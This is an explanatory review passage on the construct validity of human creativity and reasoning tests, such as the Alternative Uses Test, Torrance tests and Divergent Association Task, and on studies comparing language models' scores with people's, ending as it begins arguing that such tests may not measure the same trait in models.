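# Construct validity problems when human creativity and reasoning tests are applied to language models

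## The tests, and what it means for a test to be valid

Psychologists have used short standardised tests to measure creativity and reasoning since the mid-twentieth century. In a typical creativity test, a person spends a few minutes listing uses for a brick, or looking for a word that links three others, and the tester scores the answers. In recent years researchers have given the same tests to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn to predict the next word from huge amounts of text. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) mentions a 2022 trial of the Alternative Uses Test on OpenAI's model GPT-3, and later comparisons in which GPT-4 outscored people on a test of word association.

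Whether such a result shows that a model is more creative than the average person depends on the test's construct validity. A construct is a trait or ability, such as creativity, that a test is meant to measure but that cannot be observed directly. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a test score as a measure of its construct. For creativity tests, nearly all of that evidence comes from people, and it is more limited than the tests' popularity suggests.

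### The tests

Creativity researchers distinguish divergent thinking, which means producing many varied answers to an open question, from convergent thinking, which means finding the one answer that fits several conditions. Most of the creativity tests that researchers have given to language models test divergent thinking.

The best known of these tests is the Alternative Uses Test (AUT), also called the Alternate Uses Task, which grew out of psychologist J. P. Guilford's work. The test-taker lists unusual uses for a common object under a time limit. In *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity*, Olson, Nahas and colleagues (2021) gave students two minutes for each of five objects, including a brick, a paper clip and a rubber band. One answer for the rubber band was dental floss.

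Testers usually draw up to four scores from such a list. Fluency is the number of ideas. Flexibility is the number of kinds of idea. In Olson and colleagues' scheme, using the rubber band as an eraser and using it to grip bottles count as two kinds, while tying plastic bags and grouping wires count as one because both tie things together. Elaboration is the amount of detail, so "a catapult for firing paper pellets across a classroom" scores higher than "a catapult". Originality is how unusual the ideas are, and testers score it in different ways. Olson and colleagues used rarity, giving no points for an answer that more than 10 per cent of the sample gave (tying up hair) and three points for one that fewer than 1 per cent gave (dental floss). In *Creativity and Cognitive Skills among Millennials*, three raters marked every use for a pen from 1 to 5, and the originality score was the average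 mark per answer. The choice matters because an extra ordinary idea doesn't change a total of rarity points but lowers an average.

The Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking (TTCT), which the psychologist E. Paul Torrance first published in 1966, are a longer standardised set with norms, meaning tables that show how a score compares with those of other people. They have verbal tasks, such as imagining the consequences of an improbable event, and drawing tasks, such as completing an unfinished picture. One verbal item is close kin to the AUT: the test-taker has ten minutes to list interesting and unusual uses for cardboard boxes. A puppet theatre would be an acceptable answer. Trained raters score the list for fluency, flexibility and originality, and they tend to agree. In *The Impact of Emotional Intelligence on Domain-Specific Creativity* two raters' scores correlated at .92 or higher on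 each of the three. (A correlation, written *r*, runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of variation that two measures have in common.)

The Remote Associates Test (RAT), developed by the psychologist Sarnoff Mednick, is a test of convergent thinking. Each item shows three words, and the only correct answer is a fourth word that links them. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of cottage, swiss and cake, where the answer is cheese.

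Olson and colleagues introduced the Divergent Association Task (DAT) in 2021. The test-taker names ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. The score is the average semantic distance between the first seven valid words, which a program estimates from how differently people use those words in a large body of text. Scores average between 75 and 80 and commonly range from 65 to 90. A list that included arm, eyes, feet and hand scored 50, while one that included hippo, jumper, tomato and violin scored 95. The test takes about a minute and a half and needs no human rater, which largely explains why it is popular with people who test models.

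Three reasoning tests are also used to compare models and people. The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In letter-string analogies, the test-taker works out how one string was changed and makes the same change to another, so if *abc* becomes *abd*, then *ijk* becomes *ijl*. In Raven's matrices, the test-taker picks the piece that completes a grid of abstract patterns.

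### How psychologists came to think about validity

For much of the early history of testing, psychologists validated a test by correlating its scores with an outside criterion. If scores on a block-handling test predict which workers do well on an assembly line, an employer needs to know nothing more. This works when everybody accepts the criterion. Anxiety and creativity have no such criterion, and *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) set out what a tester should do in such cases.

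Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". A construct gets its meaning from what they called a nomological network, a set of lawlike statements that connect it to other constructs and, in at least some cases, to things people can observe. Researchers validate a test by deriving predictions from the network and checking them.

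Their example shows how the procedure works. Suppose scores on a test correlate .50 with how much a student's palms sweat on hearing of a failed exam. Using the scores to predict sweating requires no interpretation. But once somebody claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, other explanations have to be considered. Perhaps it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat. The investigator then finds that the scores correlate .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the person is, .68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career goals. The near-zero correlations matter as much as the others, because they make the ambition explanation hard to defend.

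Correlations are only one sort of evidence. Cronbach and Meehl also recommended checking whether groups expected to differ on the trait get different test scores, whether the items relate to one another as the theory predicts, and what people actually do while they answer. They also discussed coaching, using a distinction from the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen. If coaching improves both a pupil's test score and schoolwork, the test still measures intellectual functioning, but if only the score improves, the test has poor validity as a measure of it.

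In their account, validation holds only for people who accept the same network. Somebody who thinks aggression includes suppressed hostility will not be satisfied by a test validated against fistfights. Validity also comes in degrees, and a tester can sometimes put rough bounds on it. Cronbach and Meehl illustrate this with creativity. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge. If a creativity test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, at least 16 per cent of its reliable variance (.40 squared) is something other than creativity. If it also correlates .60 with a laboratory problem that calls for some creativity, 36 per cent is a tentative lower bound on the share that reflects creativity, so that share lies somewhere between 36 and 84 per cent.

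Later psychologists gave separate names to the kinds of evidence. Reliability is whether a person gets much the same score on another day, from another rater, or on another set of items. A valid test must be reliable, because a score that varies at random cannot track anything, but a perfectly reliable test can still measure the wrong trait. Convergent validity means that a test correlates with other tests of the same construct. Discriminant validity means that it does not correlate too highly with tests of different constructs, as a creativity test would with intelligence tests if it really measured intelligence. Criterion validity is how well the score predicts something that matters outside the test, such as creative work. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, add measurement invariance to the basic requirements, meaning that test-takers from different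 groups with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of scores.

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service in the United States, brought these ideas together in a 1989 handbook chapter. Messick argued that validity is a judgement about how far evidence and theory support a particular interpretation or use of a score, not a property of the test itself, so the same score can support one interpretation but not another. A high DAT score may be good evidence that a person can think of unrelated words quickly but poor evidence that they will write a good novel. Messick also identified two ways a test can go wrong: it can be too narrow for its construct, or it can pick up things unrelated to the construct. Creativity tests have both problems. In Medical Xpress' *People who are more creative can think of ideas with greater 'distances'* (2021), Olson said the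 DAT "measures only a sliver of one type of creativity". Gerwig, Miroshnik and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking* that slow typists may lose ideas on a timed test before getting them down, though typing speed has nothing to do with creativity.

### One AUT score, link by link

Michael Kane, a specialist in educational measurement, broke Messick's judgement into stages that people can check. In the approach he developed from the early 1990s onward, anyone who wants to make a claim from a test score should first write down the inferences that lead from the answers to the claim. Each inference rests on assumptions, and validation means finding evidence for them, especially the most doubtful ones.

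A student taking Olson and colleagues' version of the AUT might write four uses for a rubber band: tying up hair, string, a tourniquet and dental floss. Under their rule, these earn zero, one, two and three points, for a total of six. Someone then wants to claim that she is creative and that her school should offer her a place on a programme for creative students.

The scoring inference is the step from her four answers to the number six. It assumes that raters apply the rule consistently, which they do only moderately well. Two raters' originality scores correlated between .64 and .89 across Olson and colleagues' samples, against .99 or more for fluency, which only requires counting. The inference also assumes that rarity in this sample is a fair measure of originality. In a class of nursing students, "tourniquet" might be a common answer, and she would get fewer points for writing the same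 thing. Rarity can also change over time. Olson and colleagues report that opening the card tray of a smartphone is now among the most common uses people list for a paper clip, though it was rare a decade earlier.

The next inference, which Kane calls generalisation, is from a person's score on particular objects on one occasion to the average score she would get over many objects and occasions. The evidence for this inference is fair. When people repeat the same AUT items a month later, their rater-scored results correlate at .61 to .70 with their first attempt. The choice of objects adds further noise, since a bricklayer, for example, has an advantage with bricks.

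Extrapolation then extends the claim from listing uses to having original ideas in a studio or a laboratory. These settings differ greatly from the AUT, which lasts two minutes and doesn't require anyone to make what they propose. The only way to support the link is to show that people who do well on the test also do creative things elsewhere. The last link is the decision to give her the place, which needs evidence that students with high scores gain more from the programme than other students do. A school could lack this evidence even if it had strong evidence for the first three links.

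The chain is only as strong as its weakest inference, so good scoring cannot make up for poor extrapolation. A modest claim needs less support. For example, the claim that a test-taker gave four uses for an object, one of them rare in this sample, depends only on the scoring inference.

### How well the creativity tests work for people

In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack argues that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify construct validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. More is known about creativity tests, which have decades of correlational data, but the commonly cited figures need to be interpreted with some care.

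Schapiro and colleagues report a correlation of about .32 to .51 between the DAT and the AUT in people. The two ends of that range come from different sets of people. Olson and colleagues tested 141 students in Melbourne, and across all of them the DAT correlated .34 with AUT flexibility, .32 with originality and .22 with fluency. Two raters then picked out the 57 students who seemed to have followed the instructions and had used no special strategy, such as naming objects in the room. The correlations with flexibility and originality reached .51 and .50 only in this subset. In a second sample of students, with no screening, they were .35 and .32. In a much larger online study, where people named just one use for each of two objects, the correlation with originality fell to .13, which Olson and colleagues attributed to the imprecision of the shortened task. Without raters to screen out careless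 participants, the expected correlation between the DAT and the AUT is near a third.

Unreliability accounts for part of the shortfall. Noise in either measure lowers a correlation, and the standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. The DAT's reliability is .73 over two weeks and the AUT's is .61 to .70 over a month, so a correlation of .32 to .35 becomes roughly .45 to .52. This estimate is rough because the reliabilities come from other samples. It suggests that the two tests share about a quarter of what they measure, which is respectable for two tests of one construct but far too little to make them interchangeable.

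Olson and colleagues defend the DAT by noting that it correlates with established creativity tests at least as strongly as those tests correlate with one another. This is true, but it is weak support because established tests can correlate weakly with one another. In *Gender Differences in the Distribution of Creativity Scores*, 16 of 18 correlations between a divergent thinking test and a test of creative problem solving did not differ reliably from zero, and the other two were .17 and .18, so if both tests measure creativity, they must measure different parts of it.

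To have discriminant validity, a creativity test must measure something other than intelligence. Gerwig and colleagues pooled 849 correlations from 112 studies with 34,610 participants and found an average correlation of .25 between intelligence and divergent thinking. A 2005 meta-analysis had found .17, and they attribute the rise to their correction for measurement error rather than to any change in newer studies. Schapiro and colleagues quote .37, the top of the .31 to .37 range that Gerwig and colleagues found when the testing was exam-like, the instructions told people to be creative, and the score was originality. The link with intelligence is therefore strongest under the conditions that many creativity researchers recommend. Discriminant validity is a bigger problem for the RAT because, according to *Intelligence and Creativity in Problem Solving*, tests that involve convergent thinking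 correlate more highly with intelligence than purely divergent ones like the AUT.

Whether a correlation of .25 is too high or about right depends on the theory, as Cronbach and Meehl would have predicted. *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests* lists five positions that Robert Sternberg and Linda O'Hara distinguished, ranging from the view that creativity is part of intelligence to the view that the two are separate constructs that correlate only by accident. Sternberg and O'Hara found some evidence for each. A psychologist who holds that creativity is part of intelligence should worry that the correlation is so low.

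Criterion validity is the weakest point. Schapiro and colleagues cite two meta-analyses that put the correlation between AUT scores and self-reported creative achievement at about .17 and .22. The studies in those meta-analyses also used the Torrance tests and other instruments, so the figures apply to divergent thinking tests in general rather than the AUT alone. Achievement is often measured with the Creative Achievement Questionnaire, which Yörük (2022) describes as a self-report checklist covering ten domains. Most of the studies collected test scores and achievements at about the same time, so they show association more than prediction. Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues (2021), in *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?*, found a correlation of .16 between intelligence tests and creative achievement, so a creativity test is at best slightly better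 than an IQ test at identifying who has done creative things.

With a correlation of .2, people who score higher than 84 per cent of others on the test will, on average, achieve more than about 58 per cent of others. This can matter when comparing large groups, but it is a very weak basis for predicting one person's achievement.

The correlation between Torrance test scores and creative achievement can depend a good deal on how the tests are scored. In *Do dimensional psychopathology measures relate to creative achievement or divergent thinking?*, answers to a short adult version of the tests correlated .15 with creative achievement (not reliably different from zero) when the researchers scored them by the manual, and .32 when judges rated the creativity of the same answers directly. Weak correlations may therefore be partly due to the scoring rather than the task.

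Cronbach and Meehl's arithmetic, applied to the human figures, gives a wide range for how much of the variance in divergent thinking scores reflects creativity. If creativity is independent of intelligence by definition, the scores' correlation of .25 with intelligence rules out only about 6 per cent of the variance. Their correlation of .22 with achievement sets a tentative minimum of about 5 per cent. Creativity could therefore account for anywhere from about 5 to 94 per cent. The weak correlation with achievement may not be the tests' fault, because a questionnaire about prizes and publications is itself a poor measure of creativity. Luck, money and persistence also affect achievement, and Cronbach and Meehl warned that a criterion may be no more valid than the test.

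The psychologist John Baer thinks divergent thinking tests have a more basic problem than noise, because creativity is specific to domains. In earlier studies, Baer had the same pupils write poems, stories and mathematical puzzles, which judges then rated. Pupils who were creative at one were hardly more likely than chance to be creative at another. In a 2011 debate over whether the Torrance tests were still relevant, Baer argued that divergent thinking tests mislead, and Schapiro and colleagues cite that article for near-zero correlations with creative achievement. If Baer is right about domains, there is no general creativity for a single score to measure, and more careful scoring will not fix that.

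Kyung Hee Kim, whose 2008 meta-analysis is the source of the .22 figure, defended the Torrance tests in the same debate. Kim argued that they predict creative achievement better than other divergent thinking tests do, and that their later editions score more than fluency and originality. A long-term study by Mark Runco and colleagues (2010) also supports Kim's position. The school-age Torrance scores of 60 people still correlated moderately with their personal creative achievement fifty years later, though not with achievement that had won public recognition.

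Baer and Kim disagree less about the numbers than about how to interpret them. A correlation of .2 with a checklist that adds up scores from ten domains is about what one would expect if creativity depends on a small general ability and a lot of domain-specific skill. Baer's objection is strongest against treating the test score as a summary of a person's creativity, and much weaker against the narrower claim that people who score high on the Torrance tests go on to do somewhat more creative things.

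## The case that human tests show how creative models are

Most doubts about creativity tests, including Baer's, are about whether a score predicts what the test-taker creates elsewhere. Researchers who treat a language model's score as evidence of creativity mostly judge whether the answers themselves are creative, without making that prediction.

### Judging the product

Human creativity tests can be applied to models because psychologists usually define creativity by its results. In 2012 Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger set out what they called the standard definition, under which something is creative if it is both original and effective. Others write "novel and useful" and mean much the same. If a test asks for uses for a brick, an answer that everybody gives is not original, and one that makes no sense is not effective. The definition does not depend on who had the idea or how.

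Koivisto and Grassini (2023), in *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*, interpret the definition of creativity as crediting an agent with creative ability because of what it produces, leaving the internal process open. Researchers can therefore judge a chatbot's ideas by the criteria they use for people's. They give people and a model the same task, and raters who don't know where each answer came from score all the answers by the same rules. On this argument, if the model's answers score higher, the model did the task better, whatever went on inside it. Raters must not know the source because people think more highly of an artwork when they believe a person made it, as Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024) point out in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*.

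Guzik, Byrge and Gilde (2023), in *The originality of machines*, add a practical reason for giving models human creativity tests. Psychologists can study creativity through the person, the process, the product or the surroundings. Their measures of the person are mostly questionnaires in which people report their own achievements, habits and confidence, and it is hard to see what a chatbot's answers would mean. But scorers can mark a product, such as a list of uses for a paper clip, the same way whether a chatbot or a student wrote it.

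Haase and Hanel (2023), in *Artificial muses*, argue that neither the definition of creativity nor the usual tests require people to have the emotions, experience of the world or wish to make something that critics say chatbots lack. They add that people also get most of their ideas by recombining what they already know, and that very few people produce the world-changing work that critics mean by real creativity. Koivisto and Grassini similarly argue that a chatbot may only be retrieving a use for a box from its training data, but a person may also be remembering one.

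This reply works best with the shortest definition of creativity. Haase and Hanel also quote a longer one, from the psychologist Jonathan Plucker and colleagues, in which creativity is "the interaction of aptitude, process, and environment" that yields a novel and useful product. Under that definition, the product alone isn't enough to show creativity. Runco has also resisted the inference that others draw from the 2012 definition, and in 2023 he published an article titled *AI can only produce artificial creativity*.

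Some of the researchers who ran the comparisons hold a more cautious version of the view. Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, use "LLM creativity" only for the ability to produce very dissimilar words or combine varied ideas in a story, and they don't assume that a model does this the way a person does. Huang, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, distinguish more generally between claims about performance, which concern the quality of the output, and claims about psychological process, which concern how the output came about. A claim about performance can be true when the corresponding claim about process is false.

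If researchers claim only that a model performs well, a creativity test becomes a work sample. A baker who applies for a job bakes a loaf, and the employer can judge it by tasting it, without a theory of baking ability. Cronbach and Meehl designed their demanding procedure for traits with no accepted criterion, but on this reading the answers themselves are the criterion. Researchers then mainly need to check Kane's scoring inference, that is, whether the scores fairly record how original and effective the answers are, which depends on how each team ran its comparison.

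### The first comparisons, 2022 to 2024

The earliest comparison favoured people. Stevenson, Smal and colleagues (2022), in *Putting GPT-3’s Creativity to the (Alternative Uses) Test*, gave 42 psychology students in Amsterdam two minutes per object to list creative uses for a book, a fork and a tin can. They ran GPT-3 144 times on the same objects, with instructions and settings they had tuned beforehand. They translated the students' answers from Dutch and removed punctuation and stock phrases that would have identified GPT-3's answers. Two trained judges, who didn't know which answers came from the model, rated about 1,550 usable answers for originality, usefulness and surprise on a scale from 1 to 5.

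The students' answers were more original and very slightly more surprising than GPT-3's, while GPT-3's were more useful. The gap in usefulness was about three times the gap in originality (.55 against .17 in Stevenson and colleagues' regression). This matters for the product view because the standard definition of creativity requires both qualities. The team judged that the students did better overall because creativity researchers generally give originality more weight, but weighting the two equally could have favored GPT-3. Among both the students' answers and GPT-3's, the more original ones tended to be less useful. The team thought it "only a matter of time" before GPT-3 matched people on the AUT. However, they did not fully hold the product view, since they thought that process matters and that a brute-force search, for example, is not creative.

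Early in 2023 Haase and Hanel gave the AUT to 100 American workers from Prolific, a paid research site, and to five chatbots, including ChatGPT and the marketing tool Copy.ai. The people had three minutes for each of five objects. Six blind raters and a language model trained on earlier human ratings scored the answers for originality. Neither method found a reliable difference between people and chatbots on average. Haase and Hanel concluded that chatbots are creative, "as much or as little as humans".

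That conclusion rests on five chatbots, too few to establish that two groups are equal. The raters gave people the higher average on four of the five objects, and the difference for the fork was large (2.37 against 1.78). The chatbots may have been at a disadvantage, though, because the researchers asked them only what one can do with a fork, not for unusual uses. GPT-4 came out after the main analysis, and Haase and Hanel had only the trained model score its answers because they thought the raters would recognise them. On that scoring, an average of 9.4 of the 100 people beat GPT-4 on a given object.

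Koivisto and Grassini ran a larger comparison. They gave 256 Prolific participants 30 seconds to come up with ideas for each of four objects (a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle), and tested ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and Copy.ai eleven times each. People typically gave three short ideas per object, so the researchers told the chatbots how many ideas to give and limited each to three words. Six raters, who didn't know that any of the answers came from a machine, gave the chatbots an average of 2.91 out of 5 and the people 2.47, a gap of nearly one standard deviation. When the researchers counted only the best answer in each list, the chatbots averaged 3.61 and the people 3.18.

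The chatbots led partly because they gave no bad answers. In 7 per cent of the human trials, even the best answer rated below 2, meaning it was ordinary or made no sense, and this never happened with a chatbot. But the chatbots stayed ahead even when the researchers left out the weakest people. When the researchers tested each chatbot separately, raters scored only ChatGPT-4 reliably higher than people. A person nearly always got the highest single score for an object.

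Guzik and colleagues ran GPT-4 eight times through all six verbal activities of the Torrance tests, from asking questions about a picture (which the researchers described to it in words) to imagining the results of an impossible event. Twenty-four American undergraduates took the same test. Research assistants copied GPT-4's answers out by hand and mixed them with the students' booklets, and the test's publisher scored everything without knowing which answers were GPT-4's. All eight GPT-4 runs reached the 99th national percentile for fluency and originality, and between the 93rd and 99th for flexibility. The students averaged between the 57th and 61st percentiles on the three scores, which made them fairly typical of the 2,718 test-takers behind the norms.

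This is the strongest result for the view, because the scoring was professional and the publisher accepts only answers that fit the task, which partly checks effectiveness. Its weakness is that the students worked against the clock, while GPT-4 was limited only by the test's cap on the number of answers. The maximum originality score on each activity equals the maximum number of answers, so a test-taker who fills every line has more chances to earn originality points. But the number of answers can't explain everything. On the last activity, the impossible event, the scorers counted 95 per cent of GPT-4's answers as original, compared with 24 per cent of the students'. On several activities GPT-4 had no clear lead in flexibility, so its extra answers often belonged to the same few kinds. Guzik and colleagues asked whether AI is creative, judged by its novel output and by the accepted tests,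 and answered "yes, it is".

David Cropley, an engineering professor who studies creativity, tried the DAT on GPT-4 in the same year. According to Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025), in *Has the creativity of large-language models peaked?*, his 102 runs averaged the 82.5th percentile of human scores. Carolus, Koch and Feng (2025), in *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI*, warn against making much of this because the effect size was only about .01. But that effect size is compatible with a large lead, because it measures the share of all the variation in scores that comes from the difference between the groups. With about a hundred model runs and several thousand people, almost all the scores are people's, so even a gap of nearly one standard deviation accounts for only one or two per cent of the variation.

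Hubert and colleagues gave 151 Prolific participants and 151 sessions of GPT-4 the AUT (fork and rope), the DAT, and a task that asks for the consequences of an unlikely event, such as people no longer needing sleep. They told each GPT-4 session to list as many uses for an object as its matched participant had listed. On the AUT and the consequences task, a program scored originality as the semantic distance between the task and the answer. GPT-4 scored higher than people on all three tasks. It averaged 84.6 on the DAT, against 77.0 for people, and its lead on the other tasks ranged from about one standard deviation to about two and a half.

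The paper mistakenly gives identical test statistics for the AUT and the consequences task. These include a huge effect of which event people had to imagine, although the average scores for the two events hardly differ. GPT-4's lead is still clear from the averages and standard deviations. A more serious limit, which Hubert and colleagues acknowledge, is that they didn't score usefulness, so GPT-4's ideas could have been far less workable than people's and still have scored higher. GPT-4 also wrote much longer answers, which can affect such scores.

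### Larger samples and later models

To see whether newer models did better than GPT-4 had in 2023, Haase and colleagues tested fourteen models from about eight developers on the DAT and the AUT in February and March 2025. They ran each model 100 times on the DAT and ranked the scores against those of 8,907 people from Olson and colleagues' data. The models averaged the 60th percentile. Llama 3.3, Claude 3.7 and an early version of Grok scored higher than 80 per cent of people on average, and a small version of DeepSeek R1 scored higher than only 23 per cent. Scores also varied between runs of the same model, and only Llama 3.3 beat the average person every time.

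On the AUT, every model beat the average person, with mean ranks between the 66th and 78th percentiles. Only 3 of 1,061 model responses reached the top tenth of human scores, and Haase and colleagues infer from this that people are about 36 times as likely to have standout ideas. That inference is too strong. Model-by-model counts in the paper's preprint suggest that each "response" is a whole list of uses for one object, and the researchers had asked for 100 uses at a time. An average over so many ideas will rarely be extreme. People in the benchmark listed only about seven uses each, so one clever idea could raise a person's average a lot.

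Haase and colleagues found no sign that models had become more creative since 2023. On the DAT, GPT-4o even scored well below GPT-4, averaging 77.3 against the 84.6 that Hubert and colleagues had recorded. The evidence from the AUT is thin. Average originality on the five objects that Haase and Hanel had used rose from 3.22 to 3.67, a big difference that narrowly missed statistical significance because the comparison was so small (*p* = .059), so it may have failed to detect a real rise. Haase and colleagues suggest that developers may have reduced models' freedom of association by training them to make fewer factual errors, but they did not test this.

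Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, including Jay Olson, the first author of the DAT paper, compared models with 100,000 people on the DAT. They collected 500 answers from each model, using models released between January 2023 and June 2025. GPT-4 beat the human average, Google's Gemini Pro matched it, and the later GPT-4 Turbo scored well below GPT-4, so newer versions did not consistently score higher here either. Several leading models beat the average person, but the better-scoring half of people had a higher average than any model. When the researchers raised GPT-4's temperature, a setting that makes its choice of words more random, its average rose to 85.6, higher than 72 per cent of people's scores.

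The researchers also checked that the models were following the instructions. When they asked for ten words without asking for different ones, every model scored lower. This rules out the explanation that a model's ordinary word lists happen to score well, though Nakajima and colleagues argue that a fair test should also include a baseline of randomly drawn words.

Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues then had the three models that did best on the DAT in their main comparison write haikus, film synopses and very short stories, and measured how widely the words of each text ranged in meaning. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all three forms, but human haikus and synopses scored higher than either model's. A program did the scoring, so the results don't show which texts readers would prefer. They still weaken the case for inferring general creativity from a high DAT score, because the models' lead over the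 average person disappeared on the first task that resembled creative work.

| Study | People | Models | Test | Scorer | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stevenson and colleagues, 2022 | 42 psychology students | GPT-3, 144 runs | AUT | Two blind judges; semantic distance | People more original; GPT-3 more useful |
| Haase and Hanel, 2023 | 100 paid online participants | Five chatbots, then GPT-4 | AUT | Six blind raters and a trained model; the trained model alone for GPT-4 | No reliable difference; about 9 per cent of people above GPT-4 |
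| Koivisto and Grassini, 2023 | 256 paid online participants | ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4, Copy.ai, 11 sessions each | AUT | Six blind raters; semantic distance | Chatbots ahead on average; highest scores mostly human |
| Guzik and colleagues, 2023 | 24 undergraduates; norms from 2,718 students | GPT-4, 8 runs | Verbal TTCT | Publisher's scorers, blind | GPT-4 at the 99th percentile for fluency and originality |
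| Cropley, 2023 | Large human baseline | ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | DAT | Semantic distance | GPT-4 at the 82.5th percentile on average |
| Hubert and colleagues, 2024 | 151 paid online participants | GPT-4, 151 sessions | AUT, consequences task, DAT | Semantic distance | GPT-4 ahead on all three |
| Haase and colleagues, 2025 | Norms from 8,907 people (DAT) and 151 (AUT) | 14 models | DAT, AUT | Semantic distance (DAT); trained model (AUT) | Average rank 60th percentile (DAT), 66th to 78th (AUT); no clear rise since 2023 |
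| Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, 2026 | 100,000 people | Models from 2023 to mid-2025, 500 answers each | DAT; short creative writing | Semantic distance and related measures | Leading models above the average person on the DAT; people ahead in writing |

### Why the studies disagree

Newer models explain the broadest shift in results. GPT-3 scored lower than students in 2022, and GPT-4 outscored most people within two years. Differences between models also explain some of the disagreement within 2023, because Haase and Hanel's main comparison averaged over five chatbots of very uneven quality, one of which failed to produce a single use for a pair of trousers.

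Human performance varied just as much. Haase and Hanel concede that people may underperform when paid to think of ideas about objects they don't care about, since creative work depends heavily on motivation. Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026), in *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?*, list differences in motivation among the reasons published results contradict each other. They divided 81 psychology students into a more creative and a less creative group, and ChatGPT-4o scored between the two. A study could therefore find the same model more or less creative than people, depending on which kind of student it mostly recruited.

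Carolus and colleagues tested whether time matters too. They repeated Koivisto and Grassini's study with 50 people, then gave another 50 people two minutes per object instead of 30 seconds and told them that both the quality and the quantity of ideas mattered. The chatbots had the higher average in both versions. But the extra time and new instructions improved people's best answers, and the chatbots' lead on best answers disappeared even though nothing had changed for the chatbots. Half a minute is enough for a person to type the obvious uses for a candle and not much else, so some of the gap in the original study came from differences in typing and thinking speed. The design can't separate the effect of the time from that of the instructions, and the three raters agreed with each other rather poorly.

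The choice of test can reverse a ranking. In the preprint by Haase and colleagues, OpenAI's o3-mini ranked below most people on the DAT (36th percentile) and above most on the AUT (77th), while Gemini Pro was at the 78th percentile on the DAT and had the lowest AUT rank of all fourteen models. Average ranks on the two tests correlate at about −.48 across the models, whereas the two tests correlate at about +.3 in people. The figure for models is very uncertain because there are so few of them, but it doesn't support the idea that both tests identify the more creative models.

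Carolus and colleagues also tested convergent thinking, with different results. They used a 30-item Remote Associates Test and gave the 50 human participants 15 seconds per item. People solved 13 items on average, ChatGPT-4 solved 24, and Google's Bard (now Gemini) solved 4.

Scorers can also disagree about whether people or chatbots are more creative, even when they largely agree about individual answers. In Haase and Hanel's study, the trained model's scores correlated between .78 and .94 with the raters' averages. Yet for the fork, the raters preferred people's answers while the trained model scored the chatbots' higher, and for the tyre, the raters preferred the chatbots' answers while the model scored people's higher. Only the raters' preference on the fork was statistically reliable. Such disagreements can arise because a scorer has a small, consistent bias towards one group's style.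 In Koivisto and Grassini's study, raters put ChatGPT-4 clearly above the other two chatbots, but the three were level on semantic distance. For example, the raters preferred ChatGPT-4's idea of turning a box into a "cat amusement park" to the "cat playhouse" suggested by ChatGPT-3.5 and one of the people.

Prompt wording also affects scores. Haase and colleagues found that models averaged the 60th percentile on the DAT when the prompt named the test and the 53rd when it gave the same rules without the name. On the AUT, models did better when the prompt asked for unconventional ideas than when it asked for practical ones. Many of the differences between published studies are about this large.

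Huang and colleagues selected 104 papers from searches running to June 2026. They report that models beat the average person on divergent thinking tests in most independent comparisons, by 0.5 to 2.6 standard deviations. They did not pool the results in a meta-analysis because the tasks, the scores and the ways of controlling the number of ideas differ too much for a pooled figure to be meaningful.

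They attribute much of that spread to how strictly researchers controlled the number of ideas, and they describe the study by Hubert and colleagues as a loose case in which GPT-4 produced a long list that the team later cut down. Hubert and colleagues instead report telling each session in advance how many ideas to give. If so, their study had the same kind of control as Koivisto and Grassini's and still found larger gaps, so the number of ideas can't be the reason. The scoring is a more likely reason, because Hubert and colleagues scored answers only with a program and didn't limit the length of GPT-4's answers.

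### The claim that survives

Across these differences, the stronger chatbots from GPT-4 onwards have given answers to short verbal divergent thinking tasks that scorers rate as more original, on average, than those of students and paid online participants. The finding holds for blind human raters, the publisher of the Torrance tests and automated scoring, and it also held in a replication that gave people four times as long. The claim concerns only the answers, so evidence that chatbots work quite differently from people would not refute it.

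Even on the product view, though, showing that a model's answers are original does not show that they are creative, because the definition also requires usefulness. Of the comparisons in the table, only the one by Stevenson and colleagues rated usefulness separately, and the Torrance scorers only rejected answers that didn't fit the task. Haase and Hanel left usefulness out because it is hard to judge for ideas that nobody will put into practice. That is a fair reason, but most of these studies still collected evidence only of originality.

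## The case that human tests do not measure the same trait in models

GPT-4's answers have been found to be more original than students' answers, but calling GPT-4 more creative than most people is a claim about the model itself. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, argue that a human test can't support such a claim until researchers have validated it on models. They compare the practice to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse, so the number isn't a heart rate and a zero wouldn't mean the robot was dead.

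### From theory to score

The argument starts from how psychologists build a test, such as a questionnaire for the Big Five, a theory that describes personality with five traits: open-mindedness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The test makers start with the ways people differ in behaviour and preferences, and propose the five traits to explain them. They then write items that should each depend on one trait. For instance, "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" should depend on open-mindedness.

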